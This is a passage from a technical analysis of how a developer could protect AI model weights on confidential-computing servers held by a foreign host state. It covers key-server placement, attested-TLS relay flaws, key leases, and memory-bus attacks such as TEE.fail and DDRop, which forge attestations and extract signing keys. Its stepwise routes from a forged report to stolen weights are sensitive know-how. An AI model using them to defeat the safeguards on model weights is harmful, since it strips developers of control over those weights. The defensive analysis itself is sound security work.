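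The design also assumes that whoever physically holds the server will not tamper with the hardware. *C8s* lists the cloud provider's software and staff as untrusted but the "physical hardware host", meaning the data center, as trusted. Often one company is both, so it is untrusted as the operator of the hypervisor but trusted as the owner of the building. That makes some sense for a commercial cloud, which would lose its customers if it attached probes to their servers, but much less for a host state that wants the weights and can send its own people. Against the state, the design protects the weights only to the extent that physical attacks are difficult. The industry's stated aim is modest. The Confidential Computing Consortium, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote it, wants to make access by a machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", which corresponds to the weak reading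 of the old maxim.

### Where to put the key server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to keep the key that decrypts the weights. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, in the developer's account, since some of these services can already check attestations. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change one policy and decrypt the weights. The provider could also bypass the policy, because it runs the machines that enforce it, so a host state that can give the provider orders might get the weights without attacking the TEE.

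The developer can instead run a key server on its own machine elsewhere, so that the provider has no part in deciding whether to release the keys. But the developer then has to write the checking code, protect the keys and accept requests over the internet, and it can make mistakes in any of these.

The third place to keep the key is inside the TEE, next to the model. The TEE generates the key and never releases it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage of their own. One workaround is to keep the TEE running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, but then a power cut destroys the key.

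RAND's requirement that the key stay inside the TEE conflicts with the usual advice to keep it abroad. RAND was largely concerned with theft by the developer's own employees and by hackers who get into its offices, and a key that stays inside the TEE is safe from both. When the attacker is the host state, the key is inside hardware that the attacker already holds, and the developer has nothing to withhold. A key server in the developer's own country lets the developer refuse the next request, for instance after a seizure, but the key then exists outside the TEE that serves the model.

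A compromise would be to run the key server in a second TEE in the developer's own country. That would protect the wrapping key from most insiders and still let the developer refuse key requests. It wouldn't strictly satisfy RAND's rule, since the data key still has to go to the foreign server, but it looks like the better choice against a host state.

The key server doesn't have to be online all the time, wherever it is located. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for especially risky models, the developer could keep it offline and connect it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. A server that keeps its model in GPU memory needs to decrypt the weights only when it starts, so somebody could investigate each request.

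### The price in speed

Most companies would probably do without confidential mode if it halved a server's output. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without this protection, which used Intel's TDX, on one machine with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. Their main test model, MiniMax-M2.7, has 229 billion weights and uses 6 billion of them for each token.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss of speed |
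|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 8 | about 3% |
| The same | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, 32 requests at once | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, serving software as shipped | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched serving software | 1 | about 1% |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model (16-bit) | 8 | 13% |

The large slowdowns come mostly from software. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, and in confidential mode the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer to launch each one because the command goes through an encrypted channel. In one test, each step of text generation required about 185 launches, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. The fix is to record the launches once and replay them with a single command. Standard software also waits for each new token to be copied back to the CPU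 before it continues, and a patch moves this copying into the background.

NVLink encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 percent, a loss that software can't remove. GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so the slowdown is worst when the answer is short. Spreading a model over fewer GPUs reduces the slowdown. With four instead of eight, it fell by half, and the server kept 94 percent of its output.

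Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. Still, they published their unfavorable results too, and they explain where the time goes in enough detail for others to check. They did not measure attestation or startup, or test models spread over several servers, where confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. That gap matters for the biggest models, such as Kimi K3, whose 1.56 terabytes would not fit in the 1.46 terabytes of memory on eight B200s. Engineers also lose most of their tools for finding out why a GPU is slow, because NVIDIA disables detailed profiling in this mode to prevent leaks.

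When a model fits on one server, a developer can make up for a slowdown of a few percent by buying a few percent more GPUs, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave the protection off.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Companies mostly use confidential computing to protect customers' data. In September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added it to its Model Vault service so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see what customers send (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The same month, OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard for the opposite purpose. It "protects the model from the customer", according to OPAQUE's Imran Siddique (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

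The standard, called the Weight Custody Manifest, puts the developer's conditions for releasing the key into a signed document that accompanies the encrypted weights. The exchange resembles the one in the reference design, except that a key broker acts as the key server and GPU attestation is used only where the conditions require it. The developer can also withdraw permission later. Siddique writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the release decision must also hold up through software updates and expired authorizations. A common format could spare each developer from writing its own checking code, which is one of the risks of running a private key server.

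OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the server as one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they test only the logic of the protocol, against invented root certificates, and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. A developer would have to test the exchange on the machines it plans to use.

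OPAQUE acknowledges that even a perfect implementation cannot protect the weights from someone who has extracted an attestation key from a chip. Signatures made with that key are as valid as the chip's own, so the broker will send that person the key to the weights.

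## What do keys held abroad protect, and when does the protection end?

If the developer keeps the key on a server in its own country, the encrypted weights are safe as long as the key never enters the host state. But a server in the host state cannot run the model without the decrypted weights. The developer could decrypt the weights at home and send them over an encrypted connection, but the server in the host state would then hold both the weights and the connection's key.

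A key held abroad protects a model that isn't running. How much this helps depends on how the state gets hold of the server.

If the state takes only the disks, it gets encrypted weights that it can't read. The developer has to make sure that the disks hold nothing else, since operating systems write parts of memory to disk when memory runs short or a program crashes, and those files could contain the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about insecure backups. A careful developer can avoid these mistakes.

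A server seized with the power off is nearly as safe. The key to its encrypted memory disappears with the power, so the state can't read the memory even if it cools the chips to preserve their contents. The exception is a server that can restart on its own. If the developer stores a copy of the data key in the server's security chip to avoid fetching it from abroad at every restart, the state can restart the server too. Without that copy, every restart needs a connection that the host state can cut.

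Soldiers who know what they are doing will leave the power on, because the decrypted weights are in the GPUs' memory. They don't have to move the rack, since they control the building. The developer can refuse to send more keys, but that doesn't affect the weights already in memory. Only the hardware still protects those weights, and the state can attack it for as long as it can keep the machine running.

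Under compelled access, the developer also keeps sending keys. If the state's engineers crash a server while probing it, the operator reports a fault, and the key server sends the key again after the machine restarts. The state can keep trying as long as the developer accepts the operator's explanations.

### An hour with the key

The developer can shorten these periods by leasing the key. The loader (the developer's program inside the confidential virtual machine) must then renew the lease before it runs out or erase the weights. Suppose a one-hour lease on the key to a one-terabyte model starts at 10:00 on the server with eight B200s described earlier.

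| Time | What happens | What the host state holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00 | The loader waits for the key | The encrypted weights, without the key |
| 10:00 | The key server sends the key | Also a recording of the encrypted message, and the key itself inside the processor's protected memory |
| 10:01 to 11:00 | The model answers requests | Also the decrypted weights, inside the GPUs |
| 10:30, if someone cuts the power | Memory fades within seconds | The encrypted weights and the recording |
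| 11:00, if all goes well | The loader erases the weights and any copy of the key | The encrypted weights and the recording |
| 11:00, if the operator paused the virtual machine at 10:59 | Nothing | The decrypted weights, inside the GPUs, until the power goes off |

The last row is the weak point of any lease. Overwriting the weights takes well under a second, but the loader has to be running to do it, and the operator's hypervisor controls when a virtual machine runs. Confidential computing stops the hypervisor from reading the virtual machine, but not from pausing it. A tamper-proof clock doesn't help, because a paused program can't check the clock and the state would never resume it.

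The wipe also depends on correct code in the loader and GPU driver, and on no second copy of the weights existing. To close the gap left by pausing, the GPU itself would need a timer that clears its memory unless the developer renews the lease.

A one-hour lease also gives the state enough time to steal the weights if it finds a flaw in the serving software. Copying out the whole terabyte in an hour takes 278 megabytes per second, which an ordinary data-center network connection can handle. Getting the 32-byte key in that time would take a leak of only one bit every 14 seconds. The loader can make the key harder to steal by erasing it as soon as the weights are loaded. Loading takes less than a minute, and later renewals would need only permission to continue, not another copy of the key.

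A lease can't take back a key that the state has already extracted, though. If the state learns the data key at 10:20, it can decrypt its copy of the file at any later time. The developer can re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but the state can still decrypt its old copy with the old key. Revocation works only on keys that the developer hasn't yet sent or that the state hasn't extracted.

### What the key server can tell from abroad

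*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation reports certify what code is running but not where. It also notes that Intel and AMD say explicitly that their products aren't meant to protect against attackers who attach devices to the memory's wiring. A report therefore doesn't show whether someone has attached such a device or copied the attestation key, or whether the operator is under orders.

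A server can send the same report after the state's engineers gain compelled access as it did before. A missed renewal is better evidence of a seizure, since pausing the server or cutting its power would cause one. But a broken router would also cause one, and that was the public explanation for the outage at EncroChat's data center. A developer could treat every unexplained gap as a possible seizure and withhold the key until someone it trusts has inspected the server. Its customers would then face longer outages, and the host state would have to let the inspector in.

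### A genuine report from the wrong machine

The key server also needs to know that the machine that signed the report is the one at the other end of the connection. Most encrypted internet connections use the TLS protocol, which starts with a handshake in which the two ends agree on fresh keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, but work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that common versions fail to tie the report to the connection.

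In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects a connection to another machine that runs the same software. A developer with fifty identical servers gets the same measurement from all of them, so the developer can't tell from the measurement that the state has redirected the connection to the one server it has tampered with.

A relay attack uses two machines, a genuine confidential virtual machine and a computer of the state's own. Suppose the state has copied the private key that the virtual machine uses for its TLS connections. The state's computer can then answer the developer's call, pass the developer's random number to the virtual machine, and send back the signed report. The report contains the right public key, and the state's computer can prove that it has the matching private key, so the developer encrypts its secrets for the state.

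*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways to bind the report to the connection. The methods use two kinds of random number, the server's public key, and a value that both ends calculate early in the handshake, alone or combined. Using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks in a mathematical model of a protocol, the researchers found that none stopped relays. This is because the keys that will encrypt the data depend on the whole handshake, including the report, so a report sent during the handshake cannot contain a fingerprint of those keys.

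The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, for the confidential AI system CoCoS. Its severity score was 7.5 out of 10, the same as that of Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that exposed the memory of web servers. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the flaw also affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Sardar and colleagues still considered both companies' implementations vulnerable in September.

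They recommend attesting after the handshake, when the report can include a value derived from the finished connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes instead that the machine attest to its share of the connection's key during the handshake, and that the client send none of its data until it has verified the report. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026), Van Lare argues that the flaw is in one way of binding attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a product that it says already avoids the problem, but the argument fits the evidence.

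To use a relay, a host state first needs the private key. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, getting it takes physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar and colleagues add that bad random numbers could make a private key guessable. Some of AMD's Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signaling success, although the researchers don't show that this weakened any attested connection. A state that can extract the private key from a running virtual machine can probably extract the data key too, so a relay gives it little that it couldn't get otherwise.

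Developers should still fix the flaw, because the fix changes the protocol and needs no new hardware. The proofs cover a client calling an attested server, but in key release the attested loader is usually the client, so a developer should analyze its own protocol the same way instead of assuming that either the attacks or the fixes apply to it.

### Proof of the right building

To help show where a machine is, Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second proof to attestation, from the data center's owner. The cloud company certifies that the host computer's TPM belongs to a machine in its data center. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor measures its software, and the TPM, or a virtual version tied to it, signs its own record of the same startup. The developer checks that the two sets of measurements match. An attacker who combines a report from a server in its own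 laboratory with a TPM record from the cloud should fail this check. The researchers built the system on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved, in a formal model, that it remains secure even if the attacker controls the host's software.

A simpler scheme uses the identity number that each processor already includes in its attestation evidence. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organization that manages a machine signs a certificate for that number, and the verifier compares the certificate with that evidence. The comparison adds about 5 milliseconds, while a signed record from a hardware TPM takes about 550. Intel has a similar mechanism for its own chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, goes further and keeps a shared register of where each chip is. Members may have to see a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags before a majority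 votes to add it.

All these schemes assume that the approved building is safe. Rezabek and colleagues rely on the cloud company's concern for its reputation, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the approved organization's machines. Neither assumption holds against a host state, whose engineers will be working in the approved building. The proof would correctly show that the server is in the right data center, but this would not protect the server from those engineers.

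(A certificate tied to a chip doesn't even prove that the chip is still there. It proves that the organization once registered the chip and hasn't revoked the certificate since.)

Proof of location does block one attack. Without it, or a list of approved chips, the state could buy a server of the same model, take it apart in a laboratory to extract its attestation key, and use that key to request the weights. Sakurai's check prevents this even when the attacker has a working key, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The state then has to attack one of the developer's registered machines, and it has fewer of those to ruin in the attempt. The developer can also maintain the list itself and remove a seized server at once, without waiting for the chipmaker to revoke it.

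### Copies kept for later

The state can also copy the encrypted weights from the disks, record the messages that carry the data key across its networks, and store both until it finds a way to decrypt them. AES protects the weights. It is a symmetric cipher, so the same key encrypts and decrypts them. A public-key method protects that key in transit. If the state ever breaks this protection on the recorded messages, it gets the data key and can decrypt the weights without attacking AES.

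AI models have recently become good at finding weaknesses in ciphers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form scrambles the data in 7 rounds instead of 10, and the attack requires the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker. A terabyte of weights is about 2^36 blocks, and the state didn't choose any of them. The full cipher remains unbroken, and a developer would use AES-256, which has a longer key and 14 rounds.

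A large quantum computer would do little to change this. The best known general quantum method would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from 2^256 guesses to about 2^128 steps, which is still far too many to be practical.

Public-key methods are more likely to be broken than symmetric ciphers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, while symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy and hard to untangle. It adds that people have found only a handful of suitable structures, and that too few experts have studied them to rule out further good attacks. The other result that Anthropic published in July fits this pattern. Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, and reduced the expected work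 of breaking its smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38.

If someone builds large enough quantum computers, they will break RSA and elliptic curves, the public-key methods that most of the internet has relied on. NIST has therefore standardized replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind these replacements. One describes a new quantum attack found by Claude. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of this type of encryption. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI und Kryptografie* that a review group of 21 cryptography experts agreed that ML-KEM is not broken.

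More serious news followed five days later, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms. Both companies support a faster move to the new standards, which replace public-key methods and leave AES in use, so the weaknesses are probably in the older public-key methods. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on one common elliptic curve in March 2027, which also suggests a public-key weakness but doesn't confirm it.

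The developer's remedy is to send the key under a hybrid exchange, which combines an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM so that an attacker has to break both. The loader's one-time public key has to be hybrid too. ML-KEM public keys are long, but the attestation report only has to hold a hash of them. The developer should do this before it releases the first key, because a later upgrade does not protect messages that the state has already recorded. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

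Storing encrypted data until the encryption can be broken is less of a threat to weights than to diplomatic cables, which can still do damage after ten years. A break within a year or two would be more serious, and it has seemed more plausible since December because another state might use its AI models to find the same weaknesses.

Recordings don't matter for signatures, because forging a signature in 2035 doesn't reveal a key that the developer sent in 2026. But a state that could forge signatures today could write its own attestation reports without opening a chip. AMD's and Intel's processors sign their reports with elliptic curves. A developer can change the algorithms on its own key server, but only the chipmakers can change how the chips sign. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the US National Security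 Agency warned in December that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

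## Can whoever holds a server get past its memory encryption and forge its attestation?

A state can get a false attestation report without breaking elliptic curves, either by copying a genuine signing key out of a server or by getting a genuine chip to sign a false statement. Both methods attack the server's memory. The memory modules sit in slots next to the processor, and data travels to them over wires that a technician can reach. Confidential computing encrypts this data, but the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext (the encrypted form). It also lacks freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version. Since late 2024, academic researchers have published five attacks that exploit these weaknesses, and none needed more than about $1,000 in equipment.

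### A dictionary of ciphertexts

Server processors encrypt memory with AES in blocks of 16 bytes. They use variants called XTS and XEX, which, as Sakurai explains, mix the block's physical address into the calculation. If P is the data and T is a mask that depends on the address, the processor stores

C = E*ₖ*(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E*ₖ* is AES under the secret key and ⊕ flips each bit of one value wherever the other has a 1. Because of the mask, an observer can't see that two different addresses contain the same data. But nothing in the formula changes over time. When the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires twice, for as long as the key stays the same.

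Suppose a program stores one digit of a PIN at a fixed address and leaves the rest of the block empty. An attacker who can read the ciphertext on the wires first runs the program with their own PINs. A 0 produces ciphertext starting with 8F2C, and a 1 produces ciphertext starting with 31D7. After trying all ten digits, the attacker knows the ciphertext for each. When a customer later enters a PIN and 31D7 appears, the attacker knows the digit is 1, without having the key or any way to break AES.

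This works only if the block has few likely values and the watcher can find out which ciphertext belongs to which value. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about one of the attacks, describes the method as reading "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values.

### Keys leak more easily than weights

A 256-bit key has too many possible values to list in a dictionary, but software often uses a key in small pieces. For example, to make an elliptic-curve signature, the software picks a one-time random number *k* and multiplies a public point on the curve by it. To save time, it first calculates a table of small multiples of the point, then cuts *k* into pieces of a few bits and looks up each piece in the table. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups.

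In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a dictionary of the table entries' ciphertexts and used it to identify each entry the software picked. With four-bit pieces, the attacker has to tell 16 values apart 64 times instead of guessing one number out of 2^256.

The one-time number then reveals the permanent key. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, with

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r*·*d*) mod *n*

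where *h* comes from the hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key, and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve for the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s*·*k* − *h*) mod *n*

So the attackers had to watch only one signature. The software they attacked took the same time and used the same memory addresses whatever the key was, which is a well-known protection against eavesdroppers. That doesn't help against someone who compares the contents of those addresses, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that deterministic encryption allows attackers to break this kind of code.

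Weights are much harder to read this way. One 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which can have 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) combinations of values. Trained weights cluster around certain values, but even if each weight had only 2,048 likely values, a block would still have 2^88 likely combinations. An attacker who could test a billion of them per second would need about ten billion years to complete the dictionary. That dictionary would work for only one address, and a terabyte of weights fills 62.5 billion blocks. Smaller formats don't help the attacker, because each block then holds more weights (32 if they are 4-bit).

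Weights can also leak through the calculations that use them. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), showed that memory addresses cross the wires unencrypted, so a watcher can see which parts of memory a program uses and when. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers a neural network's weights from partial records of memory accesses inside a TEE. It improves on an older method that needs about 100 queries per weight, or about 100 trillion queries for a trillion weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching ciphertexts.

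Memory encryption therefore does not hide weights perfectly. But a large language model does most of its calculations on GPUs, whose memory is sealed in the same package as the processor and has no slot for a device that intercepts memory traffic. A state that can get a 32-byte key also has little reason to reconstruct a trillion weights one at a time.

### Old data that passes for new

If memory encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, a processor can decrypt an outdated block without any sign that something is wrong. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such encryption to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents the owner from writing a new line, the old line is still there and still makes sense.

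This matters because a lot of security depends on small changes in memory. A system that erases a permission, clears a table or records a new measurement relies on reading back what it wrote. An attacker who can restore the old ciphertext needs to know what it did at the time, but doesn't need to decrypt it.

The first version of SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, protected memory better than Intel's server processors do now. It ran on ordinary PCs and protected parts of programs (called enclaves) instead of whole virtual machines. Its encryption varied with every write, so repeated data gave different ciphertexts. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these guarantees in its server processors to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Sakurai adds that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly because it was slow.

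### Five attacks in two years

Manufacturers and their customers could once argue that tapping a server's memory was too expensive for most attackers. Chuang and colleagues cite about $170,000 for the equipment in earlier work. The newer attacks cost far less. Prices for the first three come from SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* and *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and prices for the last two come from the researchers. DDR4 is the generation of memory before DDR5, which current servers use.

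| Attack | Published | Servers | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | late 2024 | AMD, DDR4 and DDR5 | $10 | False SEV-SNP attestations |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel and AMD, DDR4 | $50 | Unencrypted SGX memory, false SEV-SNP attestations |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel, DDR4 | under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel and AMD, DDR5 | under $1,000 | Keys behind Intel's attestations, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
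| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD, DDR5 | $159 in parts | False TDX attestations, unencrypted memory of a TDX virtual machine |

All five attacks require one-time physical access to the server's memory modules and control of the software that runs the machine. A host state can get both by ordering the operator to provide them. The attacks could probably expose a language model's weights, but none of the researchers tried this.

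**BadRAM** uses a memory module that misreports its size. When a server starts, a small chip on each module reports the module's size to the processor. The researchers changed this report so that the processor would use addresses that didn't exist. The module mapped them to real memory cells, so two addresses led to the same cell. AMD's table of which virtual machine owns which page protected one address, but the hypervisor could reach the same data through the other. The hypervisor could still read only ciphertext, but *When Memory Lies*, a talk on the attack, explains that it could corrupt that ciphertext or replay old versions. AMD's security processor also keeps each virtual machine's measurement in encrypted memory, according to Asad and colleagues, so an attacker with this access can start a different virtual machine and then replace its measurement with that of an approved one.

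AMD fixed this with firmware that checks at startup whether any two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* explains that the attestation report shows whether a server has the fix. A key server can therefore refuse servers without it.

**Battering RAM** passes that check because it starts redirecting memory addresses only after startup, when the attacker flips a switch. It is a memory interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. On Intel servers, all SGX enclaves share one encryption key, so the researchers could read a victim's data in plaintext by redirecting it into their own enclave. On fully patched AMD servers, where each virtual machine has its own key, they broke attestation instead. The device worked only on DDR4, but the researchers expected that someone could build a more advanced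 one for DDR5.

**WireTap** reads memory traffic without altering it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue recorded the ciphertexts on a DDR4 server and used a dictionary of known ciphertexts to extract an SGX attestation key. They told The Hacker News that anyone with such a key can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection.

**TEE.fail** extended the method to DDR5 about a month later. The affected processors in Intel's notice include Xeon 6, the family used in the eight-B200 server whose speed Asad and Grunseid measured. Its device could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, but that was enough because whoever controls the operating system can direct the important data to that channel. Chuang and colleagues write that hobbyists could build the device from second-hand equipment using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

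Intel's SGX and TDX attestations both depend on the same Intel program, which certifies the attestation keys on each machine. The researchers extracted this program's key from a server that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They could then certify attestation keys they had made themselves and use them to sign any report on any computer.

Chuang and colleagues extracted less from AMD's processors. The newest ones have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which can stop the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues write that this closes the leak. It does for software, but a device on the memory wires can still read the ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues used such a device to extract signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside an AMD virtual machine. According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, TEE.fail also extracted AMD's attestation keys. The researchers'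 own account doesn't mention this, and AMD's security processor signs its reports itself, so the key may never cross the memory wires.

The researchers defeated NVIDIA's protection without attacking a GPU or extracting its secrets. They took an attestation from a GPU in one computer and presented it as coming from another, then ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's check. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that TEE.fail defeats the protections of "all three chipmakers". In NVIDIA's case, this means that its attestation can't be trusted once the CPU's attestation is false.

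**DDRop** returns to altering memory, this time on DDR5. The older trick of redirecting addresses no longer works there, so the device drops writes instead. It causes the memory module to reject a write as garbled and blocks the error message to the processor. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as current. DDRop works with the memory running at full speed. Earlier attack devices for DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which a loader that measured its own memory speed might have detected.

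The researchers used it to attack page tables, the lists that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. Trusted Intel firmware prepares a new page table by filling it with empty entries. If those writes disappear, the table keeps its old contents, which the researchers had chosen. Their own virtual machine could then reach any physical address in the server, and this step worked every time.

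That gave them two ways to continue. In one, they scrambled the settings of somebody else's virtual machine, including the bit that switches on debug mode. The settings were encrypted under a different key, so they couldn't choose the result, but each attempt had a 50 percent chance of switching debug mode on. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in five succeeds is 97 percent. In debug mode, the hypervisor can request the virtual machine's unencrypted memory. The attackers then restored the original settings so that the victim's attestation looked normal.

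In the other attack, they started their own backdoored virtual machine and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The chip then signed a report containing the false measurement. Intel offers a stricter memory-integrity mode that stops the debug attack but not this one. The researchers report that DDRop can also interfere with AMD's virtual machines, but they demonstrate forged attestations only for TDX.

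### From a false report to the weights

A state that has a copy of the encrypted weights and has used TEE.fail on an Intel server can forge an attestation report on an ordinary computer. The report lists recent firmware, debugging switched off, and the approved loader's measurement, which the state can calculate because the operator has the loader and can read it. The state adds the developer's random number and the hash of its own public key, signs everything with a key it has certified itself, and attaches reports from real GPUs in another machine.

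The key server's checks all pass, so it sends the data key, encrypted so that only the state can read it. The state then decrypts its copy of the file, without having to extract anything from a GPU or move a terabyte of data undetected. It could even run the model on the unprotected machine, so that customers still get their answers and the lease renewals arrive on time.

A dictionary attack could never recover a trillion weights directly, but it has now obtained them by recovering one signing key. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, points out that nobody can tell attestation reports signed with the stolen key from those of a genuine enclave. The key works until Intel learns of the theft and revokes it, and a state laboratory, unlike a university, would not report the theft to Intel.

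If the developer accepts attestations only from a list of approved chips, the state has to attack one of the developer's registered servers. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists for processors known to be in physically secure places, but a data center in the host state isn't such a place. An interposer also leaves the server working, so the state can practice on its own machines and then use the same device on the developer's.

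With DDRop, the state can get a false report without copying a key. The report comes from the registered chip, in the right building, with a genuine signature. The chipmaker therefore has no stolen key to revoke, and checking a register of chip locations would not reveal anything wrong.

The state may also be able to get the data key without forging an attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain system whose participants share a master key inside SGX enclaves. They extracted one participant's elliptic-curve private key from its enclave and used it to get the master key, without attacking the attestation system. Similarly, if a loader receives its data key encrypted under a one-time elliptic-curve key, and the state can watch the loader use the private key, the state can decrypt the message it recorded on the network. A hybrid exchange would make this harder, because the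 state would also need the ML-KEM key, which Chuang and colleagues did not attack. It would not help against DDRop's debug mode, which exposes everything in the virtual machine's memory, including both keys.

Much of this would fail if the GPU fetched the key itself, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest. The key server would still have to verify that it was connected to the GPU that signed the attestation report, not to a computer relaying the report.

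### The device has to come before the key

Someone has to switch a server off to put a device in one of its memory slots, and that erases the keys and weights in its memory. Interposers are therefore of little use to soldiers who seize a running server that nobody has prepared, because the developer won't send the key again. (They could still extract the seized processor's attestation key, which works until the developer takes that processor off its list.)

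Compelled access is much more convenient for the state, because the operator can pass off the installation as a repair. De Meulemeester and colleagues say someone can install their device in minutes, and Schneier calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack". Once the device is in place, the state can do everything else through software. A developer abroad would see nothing unusual except the restart, so it should treat a short outage followed by a perfect attestation with more suspicion than its engineers naturally would.

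The developer may not even get this warning. An attacker could tamper with memory modules during shipping, as SecurityWeek and De Meulemeester et al. both mention. The device would then be in the server from the first day, so the developer would have no normal period to compare with. A developer can buy its own modules and have its own staff install them, but memory fails fairly often in a large data center, and the operator will replace the failed modules.

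### Forgery without a device

Two recent attacks on AMD processors achieved similar results through software alone. XCA's *Mior* (2026) targets the connections that carry data between parts of the processor. While the security processor sets up the memory protections, the attackers redirect its reads and writes to a device they control. The security processor's checks succeed, but the protections remain uninitialized, so a malicious hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation.

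The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) is worse for owners of the affected chips, AMD's EPYC Milan series. It combines a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware with one in the circuit that controls access to the fuses, and extracts the secret from which the chip calculates its attestation keys. Someone with that secret can also calculate the new key after a firmware update, so updating no longer helps. (Getting such secrets out by attacking the silicon itself is a different and more expensive matter.)

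Asad and colleagues describe Milan as the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a developer can reasonably refuse to send keys to it. Software flaws of this kind recur, but they don't give the host state a particular advantage, since any attacker who controls the hypervisor can use them. Chipmakers also want to fix them, which isn't always true of attacks that require opening the machine.

### What Intel and AMD say

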